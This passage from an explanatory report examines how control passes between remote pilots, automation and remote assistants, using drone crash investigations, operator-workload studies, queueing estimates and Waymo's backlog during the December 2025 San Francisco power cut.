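| 03:32:57 | Control passes to console 2 |
| 03:32:58 | The condition lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | A warning that the engine has stopped appears on the lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera video disappears |
| 03:34:11 | The drone enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All data and video from the drone stop |

The crew had two minutes between the warning and the loss of data. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. The upper display on console 2 did not show engine data, because a camera operator has no use for it. The lower display showed several warnings in no order of urgency, and every fault set off the same tone. The technician heard the tone and thought it meant the satellite link had failed.

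According to the technician, the pilot said that console 2 had locked up as well. They decided to switch off the ground transmitter so that the drone would follow its lost-link plan, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored route. Handing control to the automation would have been reasonable if the consoles had been the only problem, but the drone couldn't climb because its engine had stopped.

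The drone was now on battery power and shut down equipment to save electricity, including its satellite link and the transponder that reported its position to air traffic control. The automatic ignition could not work without the satellite link, and the software could not reopen the fuel valve by itself. When the pilot's former instructor arrived from a nearby hangar, he saw that the levers were in the wrong positions, but by then the drone had sunk below the radio's line of sight. It crashed about 17 minutes after the transfer, within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody.

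### What the investigators asked for

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot did not use the checklist, and no instructor was in the control room, though the pilot's approval to fly required one. It also listed the repeated lock-ups, poor maintenance and weak oversight as factors.

The pilot was badly prepared for this switch. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, and 27 on the Predator B. His training records showed no specific training in moving control between consoles. The consoles had locked up 16 times since the previous December. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) reports that a switch between operating positions had also shut down the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone in July 2004. That crew restarted it. The NTSB thought the Nogales pilot should have been able to do the same if he had recognised the problem quickly,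 since console 2 was working.

The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, 17 to Customs and Border Protection and five to the Federal Aviation Administration. The NTSB asked Customs and Border Protection to have the manufacturer prevent accidental engine shutdowns and make warnings distinct, with the most urgent first. It also asked the agency to find the cause of the lock-ups, keep a backup pilot available, and develop a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight link.

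One design proposed after the accident would block a transfer while the two consoles' levers were in different positions. The NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it. Such a block is safer than a checklist because it also stops a pilot who is in a hurry. But if the first console has frozen, its lever settings may be unreadable, and a strict block would leave nobody able to fly the aircraft. The new console should therefore compare its lever positions with the aircraft's actual state, such as whether the fuel valve is open.

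Process control engineers have another solution, called bumpless transfer. When a new controller takes over, the machine keeps its current setting until the new controller's setting matches it, and only after that can the new controller change it. On a drone, the engine would keep running after the handover, and the new lever would take effect only once the pilot had moved it to "run".

Control levers can appear correctly set and still produce the wrong command. *A Failure to Calibrate*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in November 2015 a ground station tried to take control of a Reaper without first calibrating its equipment for that aircraft. The drone went into reverse thrust and stalled. Comparing lever positions by eye might not have revealed the fault, so a station also needs to check how the aircraft will interpret its commands.

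### Control that returns by itself

Unlike the Nogales pilot, who chose to move control, the pilot of a Reaper that crashed at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023 got control back without asking for it. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025) announced the findings, and the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the sequence of events.

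The pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the drone was too high, so he landed it by hand and pulled the throttle back to idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the command link failed. The drone's software applied full power and took off again, as designed, while the pilot's throttle stayed at idle. The link returned six seconds after lift-off, and engine power dropped to match the throttle. The drone stalled four seconds later. The pilot pushed the throttle fully forward 11 seconds after the link returned, but he also raised the nose too steeply, which made the stall worse. The loss came to $21.5 million.

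As a standard precaution against this, Reaper crews can either move the throttle to match what the automation is doing or switch off the ground transmitter so that the drone keeps flying itself. The crew had 15 seconds to do one of these and didn't. The investigating officer named the link failure and this omission as the two causes. The pilot had over 1,500 hours on the Reaper and the crew knew the link was unreliable, so inexperience doesn't explain the omission. They recognised that the drone was going around for another attempt, but apparently didn't realise that the lost-link software was flying it.

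The accident also supports requiring the pilot to accept control explicitly. If the drone had kept climbing until the pilot pressed a button, the link's return would have done no harm. Nor would it have done any if the autopilot had been landing the drone, because the software reverted to the pilot's lever only during a manual landing. Explicit acceptance takes a moment, which is a drawback when the pilot needs control urgently, but at Kanoya the delay would have helped.

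A delivery drone crashed in England in March 2025 because a second controller connected to it in flight with the wrong setting (UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch [AAIB], 2025). The drone, a 38.9 kg Phoenix Wings Orca, was shuttling between a farm and a field beside Coventry Hospital. The remote pilot controlled it from a computer some miles away. A safety pilot at the hospital had a short-range hand controller with a switch that could arm or disarm the motors.

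The two pilots were supposed to set their controllers to "disarm" after each landing and back to "arm" before take-off, coordinating by radio. On the sixth flight, the safety pilot's switch was probably still at "disarm" when the drone left the farm. This had no effect at first because the hand controller was out of range. Fifty-two seconds after take-off, the drone came within range, received the signal and cut its motors. The operating company had not realised that disarming also disabled the parachute. The drone fell from 60 metres into a public wood and injured nobody.

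The manufacturer had foreseen this case and designed the drone to ignore "disarm" from a newly connected controller until the switch had moved to "arm" and back. But in November 2024, it added a 200-millisecond filter to remove glitches from the signal, which defeated the protection. The manufacturer released the software without retesting that case.

After the crash, the manufacturer corrected the software, and the company added a check that the two controllers' switches match. The manufacturer considered a safety pilot unnecessary and said that no other Orca operator used one, while the company was still considering whether it needed one. One crash isn't enough to settle this, since a safety pilot might prevent other accidents. But each extra controller that can stop the motors needs its own protection against a switch left in the wrong position.

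### The right action in the wrong mode

An operator makes a mode error by taking an action that would be right in one automation mode while the system is in another. Many small drones stop and hover when the operator releases the stick in position mode, but drift with the wind in a mode that only keeps the aircraft level. An operator who forgets which mode is on may release the stick beside a building, expecting the drone to stop.

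A Reaper crash in Nevada in June 2016 shows how a transfer can lead to a mode error. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a new crew took control while the autopilot was holding the drone at 8,500 feet. Their station had a stored minimum altitude of 9,000 feet. The crews had discussed the handover by telephone, but no rule required them to mention that setting.

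About a minute later, the new pilot changed the lost-link heading on a menu of presets. This sent all the presets to the drone, including the minimum altitude, and it began to climb. The pilot thought the climb was a malfunction and selected "landing configuration", a manual mode. This mode stopped the autopilot from holding altitude and speed and turned off the stall protection. The nose stayed 9.5 degrees up while the power dropped from 100% to about 30%.

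The pilot found the real cause within nine seconds of his colleague remarking on the climb. He reduced power to 6% to keep the drone from speeding up as it descended, then changed the minimum altitude to 8,000 feet. With the altitude hold on, this change would have let the autopilot bring the drone back down, but the drone was in manual mode, so he had to lower the nose himself. The drone stalled and crashed about a minute after his colleague's remark.

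The investigating officer blamed the pilot for concentrating on the handover checklist and missing the stall warnings. A checklist would have saved the aircraft at Nogales, but this one distracted the pilot from flying. Crews could avoid both problems by completing as many items as possible while the other station still has control, and by stopping the checklist if the aircraft does anything unexpected.

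A better mode display might have prevented the error. "Altitude hold" alone doesn't explain a climb, but "climbing to 9,000 feet, minimum altitude" would have shown the pilot the reason before he switched modes. After the switch, the display also needed to show clearly that nothing was holding the drone's speed or protecting it from a stall.

Pilots can also change mode by accident. One pilot in the study by Hobbs and colleagues meant to lower the landing gear but, out of muscle memory, pressed the red button that turned off the stability system. The aircraft banked 20 degrees before the pilot recovered it. A mode display can help a pilot recover faster, but separating the controls or asking for confirmation is more likely to prevent the slip.

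### Who is responsible during a changeover

Long drone flights can involve many changes of crew. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) describes a Reaper flight in December 2024 in which a crew near the Mediterranean launched the drone at 13:00 and passed it to a crew in Missouri. A new pilot took over at about 14:50 and a new sensor operator at about 16:00. At 17:00 that pilot was briefing the next one when the propeller lost its connection to the engine. The failure was mechanical and unrelated to the changeover. But emergencies can begin during a briefing, so a crew needs to agree beforehand who will respond.

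Pilots in crewed aircraft hand over control with a spoken exchange. One pilot offers control, the other says "I have control", and the first confirms it. Until then, the first pilot keeps flying. Remote crews can do the same, and their control stations can also show who is in command.

A transfer can take both crews' attention away from the flight, and a second crew then offers little protection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Error Doomed Predator* reports that a drone hit mountains in Afghanistan in October 2009 while a pilot there was handing control to a pilot in the United States. The investigators blamed both operators for focusing too narrowly.

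Mistakes can also go unnoticed when one person checks the equipment and another uses it. In another crash, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Doomed Reaper*, technicians had configured a throttle wrongly. The pilot who did the preflight inspection skipped part of the checklist and missed the mistake, and a different pilot later flew the drone. Moving the throttle in flight produced reverse thrust. A pilot who takes over after the checklist is finished cannot tell which items someone skipped, so the settings that could bring down the aircraft are worth checking again.

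In *The unseen hand*, Hobbs tells Marchbank that a remote pilot may hand the aircraft to someone on another continent and then go home. In an airliner, the relieved pilot is still on board and can answer questions. Hobbs suggests adapting the airlines' "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions during critical parts of a flight, to crew transfers. Having extra people present doesn't guarantee clarity. When a British Army Watchkeeper drone crashed while landing in June 2018, the control station held two pilots, an instructor, a spare pilot and someone keeping the log. Lynch, Banks and colleagues conclude from that accident, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, that clearly defined roles are important.

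### A lost link hands control to an old plan

When the radio link fails, control passes to the automation whether or not anyone is ready. The drone detects that commands have stopped, waits for a set time and then follows a stored plan. One pilot in the incident study lost the link for about a second behind a mountain peak, 90 km from the antenna, and the aircraft went into its emergency mode. A longer wait would avoid unnecessary switches like this, but in a ten-second wait a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres while no one can redirect it.

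Each common plan suits some situations and fails in others.

| Stored plan | When it works for the delivery drone | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The route is clear and the customer is close | The operator was about to cancel the delivery |
| Hold | The link returns within a few minutes | The battery runs down while the drone waits |
| Return | The depot is within range and the way back is clear | The wind has changed, or a crane now stands on the route |
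| Land | There is open ground below | There is a road or a crowd below |

A plan can be correct at take-off and wrong later in the same flight. Suppose the delivery drone has battery for 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, at 15 metres per second. In still air it can go 6.75 km and return. With a tailwind of 5 metres per second, it flies out at 20 and back at 10, so its furthest safe distance *d* in metres is given by

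*d*/20 + *d*/10 = 900,

which makes *d* 6,000 metres. If the link fails at 6.5 km, a plan checked only for still air will turn the drone round, and it will come down 750 metres short of the depot. The customer, 8 km out, was only 75 seconds ahead. Software that recalculated the range during the flight could switch the plan from "return" to "continue" at 6 km and show the operator the change.

The Nogales investigation found an outdated lost-link plan as well as a mismatched lever. The pilot who set up the mission had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, but the drone later operated in airspace between 14,000 and 16,000 feet. Without an engine, the drone could not have held either altitude. On a flight with a working engine, however, the low setting could have taken the drone out of its reserved airspace and made the link harder to recover. The NTSB found that pilots did not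 know what route the drone would initially take after losing its link. The agency operating the drone had also changed some of the stored routes without telling air traffic control.

The plan also didn't direct the drone to a safe place to crash, so if the link never returned, the drone would circle until it ran out of fuel and then crash somewhere along the route. The NTSB asked for routes that reduced the risk to people on the ground and ended in a safe crash zone. It also asked for training on what the drone would do when it lost the link.

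Knowing the plan also helps a pilot decide whether to cut a faulty link. At Nogales, cutting the link left a drone with no engine power to follow a plan that required it. Marchbank recounts that in August 2021, the pilot of a Global Hawk, another large military drone, left the link connected after a workstation locked up. The drone stayed too high on its way back to base, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Investigators concluded that it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link. A pilot with a frozen console therefore needs to know whether the aircraft can carry out its stored plan, and whether a half-working link is preventing the plan from starting.

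Stored plans often work, but drones don't always follow them. AAIB (2025) describes a Tekever AR5 drone that lost contact when its control unit lost power. It flew in a holding pattern until the crew set up emergency communications and flew it home. AAIB records from November 2024 describe a small survey drone that lost its link on the Isle of Man and flew out of sight, even though its return-to-home feature had been set. That account comes largely from the pilot, and nobody established why the drone failed to return.

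An operator can more easily notice that the stored route is out of date if the map shows it, along with its height and end point. Every shift briefing should also cover the route, because the person who entered it may have left hours before the drone uses it.

### Automated final flight under jamming

In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam radio links so heavily that attack drones often lose contact before they reach a target. Some drones therefore let the operator select a target on the video while the link still works, and software then tracks the target and flies the last stretch. The operator chooses this handover in advance, unlike one caused by a lost link on a delivery flight, but may be unable to reverse it.

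Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such automation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If that is right, the average number of drones used per successful strike would fall from 5–10 to fewer than two.

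These are battlefield estimates, not a controlled comparison, and they depend on which flights are counted. If a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on and 30 of those hit, the success rate is 75% among drones that locked on but 30% among all those launched. The crews, targets and amount of jamming may also differ between the two kinds of drone. Much of any gain presumably comes from being able to continue the attack after the link is lost, so it would be smaller where the link holds.

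The software can also lose the target behind smoke or trees, or follow a similar object instead. If a civilian walks into view after the link fails, the operator may not see them and can't call off the attack.

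## One operator, many drones

The operator in the crane example took 14 of the 15 seconds available, and would have failed if another drone had needed attention at the same time. Companies still want each operator to supervise many drones, because one person per aircraft is expensive.

The usual first estimate of how many drones one operator can handle is called fan-out, which researchers first used for ground robots. Suppose a drone can fly unattended for a time NT (neglect time) before it needs help, and the operator then spends a time IT (interaction time) putting things right. While that drone flies alone again, the operator can help NT/IT others, so

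fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

If each delivery drone goes 20 minutes on average between requests for help and each request takes 1 minute, fan-out is 20/1 + 1 = 21. The operator works through all 21 drones and returns to the first just as it needs help again. This works only if the requests are evenly spaced and the operator is busy every minute of the shift.

### Adding the waits

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treated this figure as an ideal and added the delays it leaves out. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need help together, one has to queue. A drone also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Adding both delays as a wait time, WT, gives

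fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Switching between drones takes time too. The operator has to recall where the new drone is, what it was doing and how much battery it has left. Cummings and Mitchell count this reorienting as part of the interaction time, because they couldn't tell from mouse clicks when someone had finished it. If reorienting added half a minute to each one-minute request, even the original formula would give 14 drones instead of 21.

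Queueing theory can estimate how long drones wait in line. Suppose requests arrive at random and vary in length, averaging one minute, and the operator answers them in order. With *n* drones, the operator is busy for a fraction *ρ* = *n*/20 of the time, and the average wait in a simple one-server queue is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) minutes.

| Drones | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, corrected for a small fleet | Requests that wait over 4 minutes (corrected) |
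|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 0.6 minutes | 3% |
| 16 | 4 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 13% |
| 18 | 9 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 19% |
| 21 | Grows without limit | 3.2 minutes | 32% |

The simple queue overstates the waits because it assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many drones are already waiting. In a small fleet, each waiting drone leaves one fewer that can request help. The last two columns account for this.

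Even the corrected waits are long compared with the time available for some requests. The operator in the headwind flight had a little under five minutes, so a similar request would probably fail if it waited four minutes. With 21 drones, about a third of requests would wait at least that long.

The revised formula allows 10 drones, or 11 with the corrected waits, about half the original 21. Finding this limit takes some trial and error because the wait depends on the number of drones. With 10 drones, the simple queue gives a wait of 1 minute, and the formula allows 20/(1 + 1) + 1 = 11 drones. With 11, the wait rises to 1.2 minutes and the formula allows only 10.

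The revised formula counts some of the operator's time twice. While one drone queues, the operator is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. The result is therefore better read as a warning about delay than as the point at which the operator runs out of time. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction. They also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. In the simple queue, the operator passes that threshold at 14 drones.

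### Ten requests from one storm

All these figures assume that drones need help independently of one another. If a storm hits ten drones and they all need help at once, the operator attends to the first immediately, but the last waits 9 minutes.

If every drone has the same time budget as in the headwind flight, the operator finishes with the fourth after four minutes and the fifth after five, which is just too late. Six of the ten drones can no longer get back to the depot. To reach all ten in time, the company would need three operators for a fleet that normally keeps one busy about half the time.

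The company would see little sign of this in its averages. Ten drones that each request help every 20 minutes make 1,200 requests in 40 hours. One storm in that time adds ten more, or less than 1%. If the company set its staffing by the average number of requests, it would see an operator who is idle about half the time and might well add drones.

Causes that affect many drones at once therefore matter more than the average rate of requests. Besides weather, they include radio failures, closed landing sites and faulty software updates. A company can estimate the danger by listing these causes and working out, for each one, how many drones would need help at the same time and how long the last drone to get help could safely wait.

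Extra operators are only one solution. If the same response suits every drone, the operator could order all ten back to the depot with one command. But the drones in the storm may be at different distances from the depot and have different amounts of battery left, so a command that saves eight could strand the other two. The software would need to identify those two so that the operator could deal with them first.

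### Drones that wait unnoticed

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the longest delays came from problems that operators had apparently overlooked. Twelve people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew themselves, while the participants changed routes and approved or carried out attacks. Each participant completed one session with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

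Participants took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone after selecting it. Drones waited an average of 35.0 seconds while the participant worked on another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the participant didn't seem to realise they needed help. Typically, a drone circled a target because the participant had forgotten to fire, or flew into a threat area and nobody redirected it.

Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four planning aids the participant had. The 36% drop came with the most automated aid, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This aid left participants with less to do, but they still overlooked drones that needed a new route.

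Another aid predicted busy periods and recommended ways to spread out the work. Improving the schedule became an extra task, and in the harder session the people using the aid became so absorbed in it that they lost track of the drones. Long queues built up late in the mission. Following a recommendation sometimes removed one conflict and created another.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Only three people used each aid. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment never tested whether people could handle the number the formula predicted. The missions also ran several times faster than real time, which made them busier than real ones. Cummings and Mitchell counted a drone as unnoticed whenever it needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, so some of that time may have been spent thinking.

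A drone that needs help should wait unnoticed for less time if it sends an alert, as the headwind drone did. Alerts can't eliminate these waits, because some problems never trigger an alert. An operator with ten drones has less time to spot these problems in each drone than an operator with one.

### Monitoring fifteen, directing three

The number of drones one person can handle depends heavily on the task. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, ran a series of simulator studies with experienced military operators. They concluded that one operator could monitor the health of up to 15 drones but direct the missions and cameras of no more than three.

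In the monitoring study, five operators first compared 13 readings from each of five drones with a paper checklist. They needed five minutes to check one drone, found the work exhausting within an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth. The researchers then marked each reading as normal, borderline or faulty, and put all the drones on one screen. Checking a drone now took two minutes, and operators detected most faults within about five seconds. With further changes to the display, they could monitor 15 to 17 drones. In one version, they reported high workload and a feeling of losing control when the 17th was added.

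Detecting a fault was much easier than explaining it. Operators still took an average of 13 minutes to find the cause, until the researchers added graphs of how each reading had changed. With the graphs, operators found the cause in under five minutes in 95% of cases. But they could then manage only 10 drones, because they spent more of their time investigating faults. A company that sets its ratio only by how many drones an operator can watch may therefore leave no time for diagnosis.

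Directing cameras was harder still. Two drones worked well when they followed the same target and one automatically positioned itself relative to the other. Ten operators kept the target locked in view 42% of the time with such a pair, and 31% with a single drone. But when the same ten had to use three drones to guard a building, track a vehicle and scan a shoreline, seven gave up before the end.

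Porat and colleagues then asked whether a team would do better than one person with the same number of drones. The table shows the results for three drones watching vehicles enter and leave a building.

| | Three operators | One operator with extra software tools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicles entering | 1% | 3% |
| Reported the same vehicle more than once | 25% | 8% |
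| Time for the mission to settle down | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The team missed less than single operators did but spent longer coordinating. With four drones, single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds, while a team of four talked constantly and still duplicated reports. Adding people helps most when they can divide the work without overlap, for example by each covering a separate area.

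These studies had between five and ten participants per condition. The monitoring study used the same five people for each new display, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The single operator in the table also had tools that the team lacked. The gap between monitoring and directing is too large for these problems to explain, but the figures of 15 and three are specific to these displays and missions.

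### From three drones to more than six

*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) measured how people's workload changed as a fleet grew during a mission. Five aerospace students searched for simulated wildfires for half an hour, starting with three drones and having more than six by the later stages. They also had to look after each drone's fuel, navigation and radio link.

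| Average rating | First 10 minutes | Second 10 minutes | Third 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 2.9 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Situation awareness | 9.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

Planke and colleagues observed that the mission's complexity grew much faster than the number of drones, mainly because the drones' tasks affected one another. Going from three drones to six, for example, raises the number of pairs that might search the same ground or get in each other's way from 3 to 15. The fan-out formula has no term for interactions between drones, so it leaves out this extra work.

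The students could reduce their work by grouping drones into teams and assigning each team an area. The software then planned the routes and divided up the search. Most students directed the drones one at a time at first, then switched to managing teams as the fleet grew. They seemed to keep better track of the mission when they managed teams.

Grouping drones into teams changed the task, but students still had to take over a single drone to fix a fault or pinpoint a fire, and they sometimes failed to. Some were busy elsewhere or had overlooked the drone, and others assumed the software would solve the problem. Students who refused to use teams said the automation was not transparent or reliable enough to trust. A team display that hides each drone's condition would probably make failures to take over more common.

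The researchers also recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and tracked how randomly the students' eyes moved between drones. A combination of the two measures correlated fairly well (0.73 on average) with a score for unfinished maintenance tasks. Systems might therefore be able to detect an overloaded operator without interrupting them.

But the correlation is easy to overrate. Each extra drone could add up to six points to the maintenance score, so the score tended to rise as the mission went on. Anything else that rose over the half-hour, including fatigue, would have correlated with it. The brain measure was also almost as high during the rest afterwards as in the middle of the mission. Planke and colleagues suspect that the students weren't resting properly, but the measure may partly reflect time spent on the task instead of workload. Every student went through the phases in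 the same order, and the search area grew along with the fleet, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of adding drones.

### Ratios in service

Some delivery operators already watch more drones than the students did. MIT Technology Review profiled Trevor Wischnewsky, a remote pilot at the drone-delivery company Flytrex in Texas, who watches up to ten drones at once. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he monitors deliveries from an operations centre and doesn't normally fly the drones, but the company trains its pilots to take over if necessary. He recalled bringing one drone back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off.

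The revised formula also allowed ten drones in the earlier example, but this is a coincidence, because the example's request rate was invented. Flytrex's drones deliver within a three-mile radius, so a sudden wind could easily affect several at once. An operator may be able to watch fewer drones safely on a gusty day than on a calm one, even if the regulator allows the same ratio on both.

Self-driving taxis operate with many more vehicles per person. Waymo (2026), which runs the largest such service in the United States, reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. These agents advise the cars but don't drive them. If the whole fleet were on the road, the agents would stay below 70% busy only if each car needed less than about one minute of help an hour.

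Outsiders can't check whether the cars need less than that. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey questioned seven self-driving vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, and said none had disclosed how often their remote staff step in. Without that rate and the length of each intervention, a ratio of 43 to 1 could mean either that the cars are very capable or that the control room is overloaded.

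### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused the kind of overload described in the storm example. It affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that the car then waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly.

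During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but a "concentrated spike" in requests for human help created a backlog and added to the congestion, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). City officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

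Spread evenly over the 11 hours from noon to 11 p.m., 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute check, the checks would have kept only about 11 agents busy. Waymo had around 70 on duty two months later, though they served all its cities, and the 7,000 crossings don't include cars that got stuck. Even so, the number of crossings probably wasn't enough to cause the backlog by itself. Requests may have come in bursts or taken much longer than a minute, or the company may have handled the queue badly.

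Some evidence suggests that requests for help bunch together. A Waymo director told San Francisco city supervisors that the cars had handled the early part of the power cut well. The Voice of San Francisco reports that requests built up in the evening as the cars reached more intersections where the traffic lights were out.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor handling of the queue could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of agents alone would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free certain cars first. A system that answered requests in order could spend time on a car that was still blocked. Smith called this speculation, but it would help explain the gap between the average load and the backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, similarly told Fortune (2025) that the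 problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo acknowledged that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for police, firefighters and other first responders. A drone company could face the same problem if its operators also took calls from air traffic control. Assigning a separate person to outside calls would cost more on quiet days, but that person could still answer when every drone needed help.

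During the power cut, Waymo paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over, so one decision dealt with many of them. It then began giving the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo described the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment that had worked in smaller power cuts. Making fewer requests should shorten the queues, but it also removes a human check. Whether this is safe depends on how often the agents' answers had changed what a car would have done.

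Waymo's cars could wait for an answer without running out of power, so a queue only delayed them. A multirotor uses its battery just to stay in the air, so a drone company that copied the "wait for an answer" rule could lose aircraft in a similar queue.

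## Deciding when control changes hands

The operator in the storm example was busy about half the time on an ordinary day, but got ten requests at once during the storm. More automation would have helped then, but it would have left the operator with even less to do on quiet days. The company could keep the same division of work in all conditions, let the operator change it, or have the software change it.

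Under a fixed division of work, designers decide in advance what the automation does. With adaptable automation, the operator changes how much of the work the automation does. With adaptive automation, the software adjusts that share in response to events or the operator's state. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim of adaptive automation as supporting people only when their performance is in jeopardy.

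| | What triggers a change | What it costs the operator | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, beyond handovers planned in advance | Workload that rises and falls with the day | Too little help in a storm and too little to do in calm weather |
| Adaptable | The operator's decision | Time to notice the need and change the setting | A busy operator doesn't get round to asking for help |
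| Adaptive | An event or a measurement | Keeping track of who is doing what | The software changes control at a bad moment, or the operator misses the change |

With a fixed division of tasks, operators always know which ones are theirs and can practise them. Any flexible arrangement has to bring enough benefit to make up for losing this predictability.

Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, prefer adaptive to adaptable systems for dealing with mental fatigue, because an adaptable system relies on people to judge their own mental state accurately. This is a good argument about fatigue, which people can be slow to notice, but it is weaker for external problems. The pilots interviewed by Grindley and colleagues took control to avoid weather that their systems had not warned them about. An operator who sees a storm on the forecast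 can also hand over routine work before the requests arrive, without having to judge how tired they are.

Fatigue also makes switching tasks harder. In several experiments that Hinss and colleagues review, switching tasks slowed people more and caused more errors as they grew tired, although one experiment found no effect. These effects were smaller when people had a cue or time to prepare. An adaptive system that reacts to fatigue may therefore impose a change on an operator who is less able to handle it, so it should announce the change beforehand if there is time.

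### What can trigger a change

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists the main triggers for adaptive automation: critical events, the operator's performance, bodily signals, models that predict when an operator will struggle, and combinations of these.

With an event trigger, the software might start handling routine requests whenever the forecast shows strong gusts. Operators can easily understand this rule, and it can shift work to the software before they are overloaded. But designers have to anticipate the event, and the rule applies whether or not the operator is coping.

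A performance trigger responds to how the operator is coping, but only after their work has begun to suffer. It also needs enough observations to distinguish a real decline from chance. Suppose the software offers help if the operator notices fewer than two of four changes on a map. An operator who normally notices half of them would fall below that threshold 31% of the time by chance alone. One who normally notices only a quarter would still notice at least two, and so get no offer of help, 26% of the time. Waiting for more changes would make the measurement more accurate but delay the help.

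Poor performance on one task can also be a sensible choice, as when an operator ignores routine photographs to save a drone. Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, studied a trigger that used each task's priority and frequency as well as performance, which could help a system recognise such choices.

Heart rate, brain activity and eye movements can provide a continuous signal without interrupting anyone, but the signal is often hard to interpret. In Planke and colleagues' wildfire experiment, a brain measure stayed high during rest, so a system using it to decide when to take over might have done so when people had no work.

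Self-report needs no sensors, but it interrupts the operator, and an operator handling ten urgent requests may not answer. The ratings also may not reliably predict when operators take over, because Griffiths and colleagues found that the links between ratings and takeovers changed from one experiment to the next.

A system that correctly detects that an operator is overloaded could still take over the wrong task. *What to Automate* (2013) starts from the idea that people have several kinds of mental capacity, so automation helps only if it relieves the one under strain. An operator with too much to look at, for example, may gain more from a spoken alert than from software that steers.

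### Does it matter when the help arrives?

Parasuraman and colleagues gave 16 people a series of five-minute reconnaissance missions with a simulated drone and a ground vehicle. Participants identified targets in the drone's view, answered radio messages and, when the ground vehicle stopped, chose whether it should continue or take another route. They also pressed a key whenever they noticed an icon on the map had moved.

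In the manual condition, participants did all of this without help. In the static condition, software began identifying the drone's targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the participant had detected fewer than half of the first four map changes. The first two rows of the table cover the second half of the mission.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
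| Map changes detected | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation improved on manual work on all three measures. Adaptive automation also did significantly better than static automation on map changes and workload, but not on situation awareness. The results section reports a 54% gain over static automation on map changes, but the percentages in the table, 57.8 and 42.9, give a gain of about 35%.

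This gain is hard to credit to adaptation, because the two automated conditions were almost the same. When the radio task was hard, every participant in the adaptive condition fell below the threshold and got the software's help. When it was easy, three participants got no help the first time and one got none the second time. So in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the help arrived halfway through, exactly as it did in the static condition. Leaving out the participants who had not needed help did not change the statistical results. Tailoring the help to people's needs therefore can't explain why they did better in the adaptive condition even when they got the same help at the same time. The difference may be due to chance or to something else that differed between the conditions.

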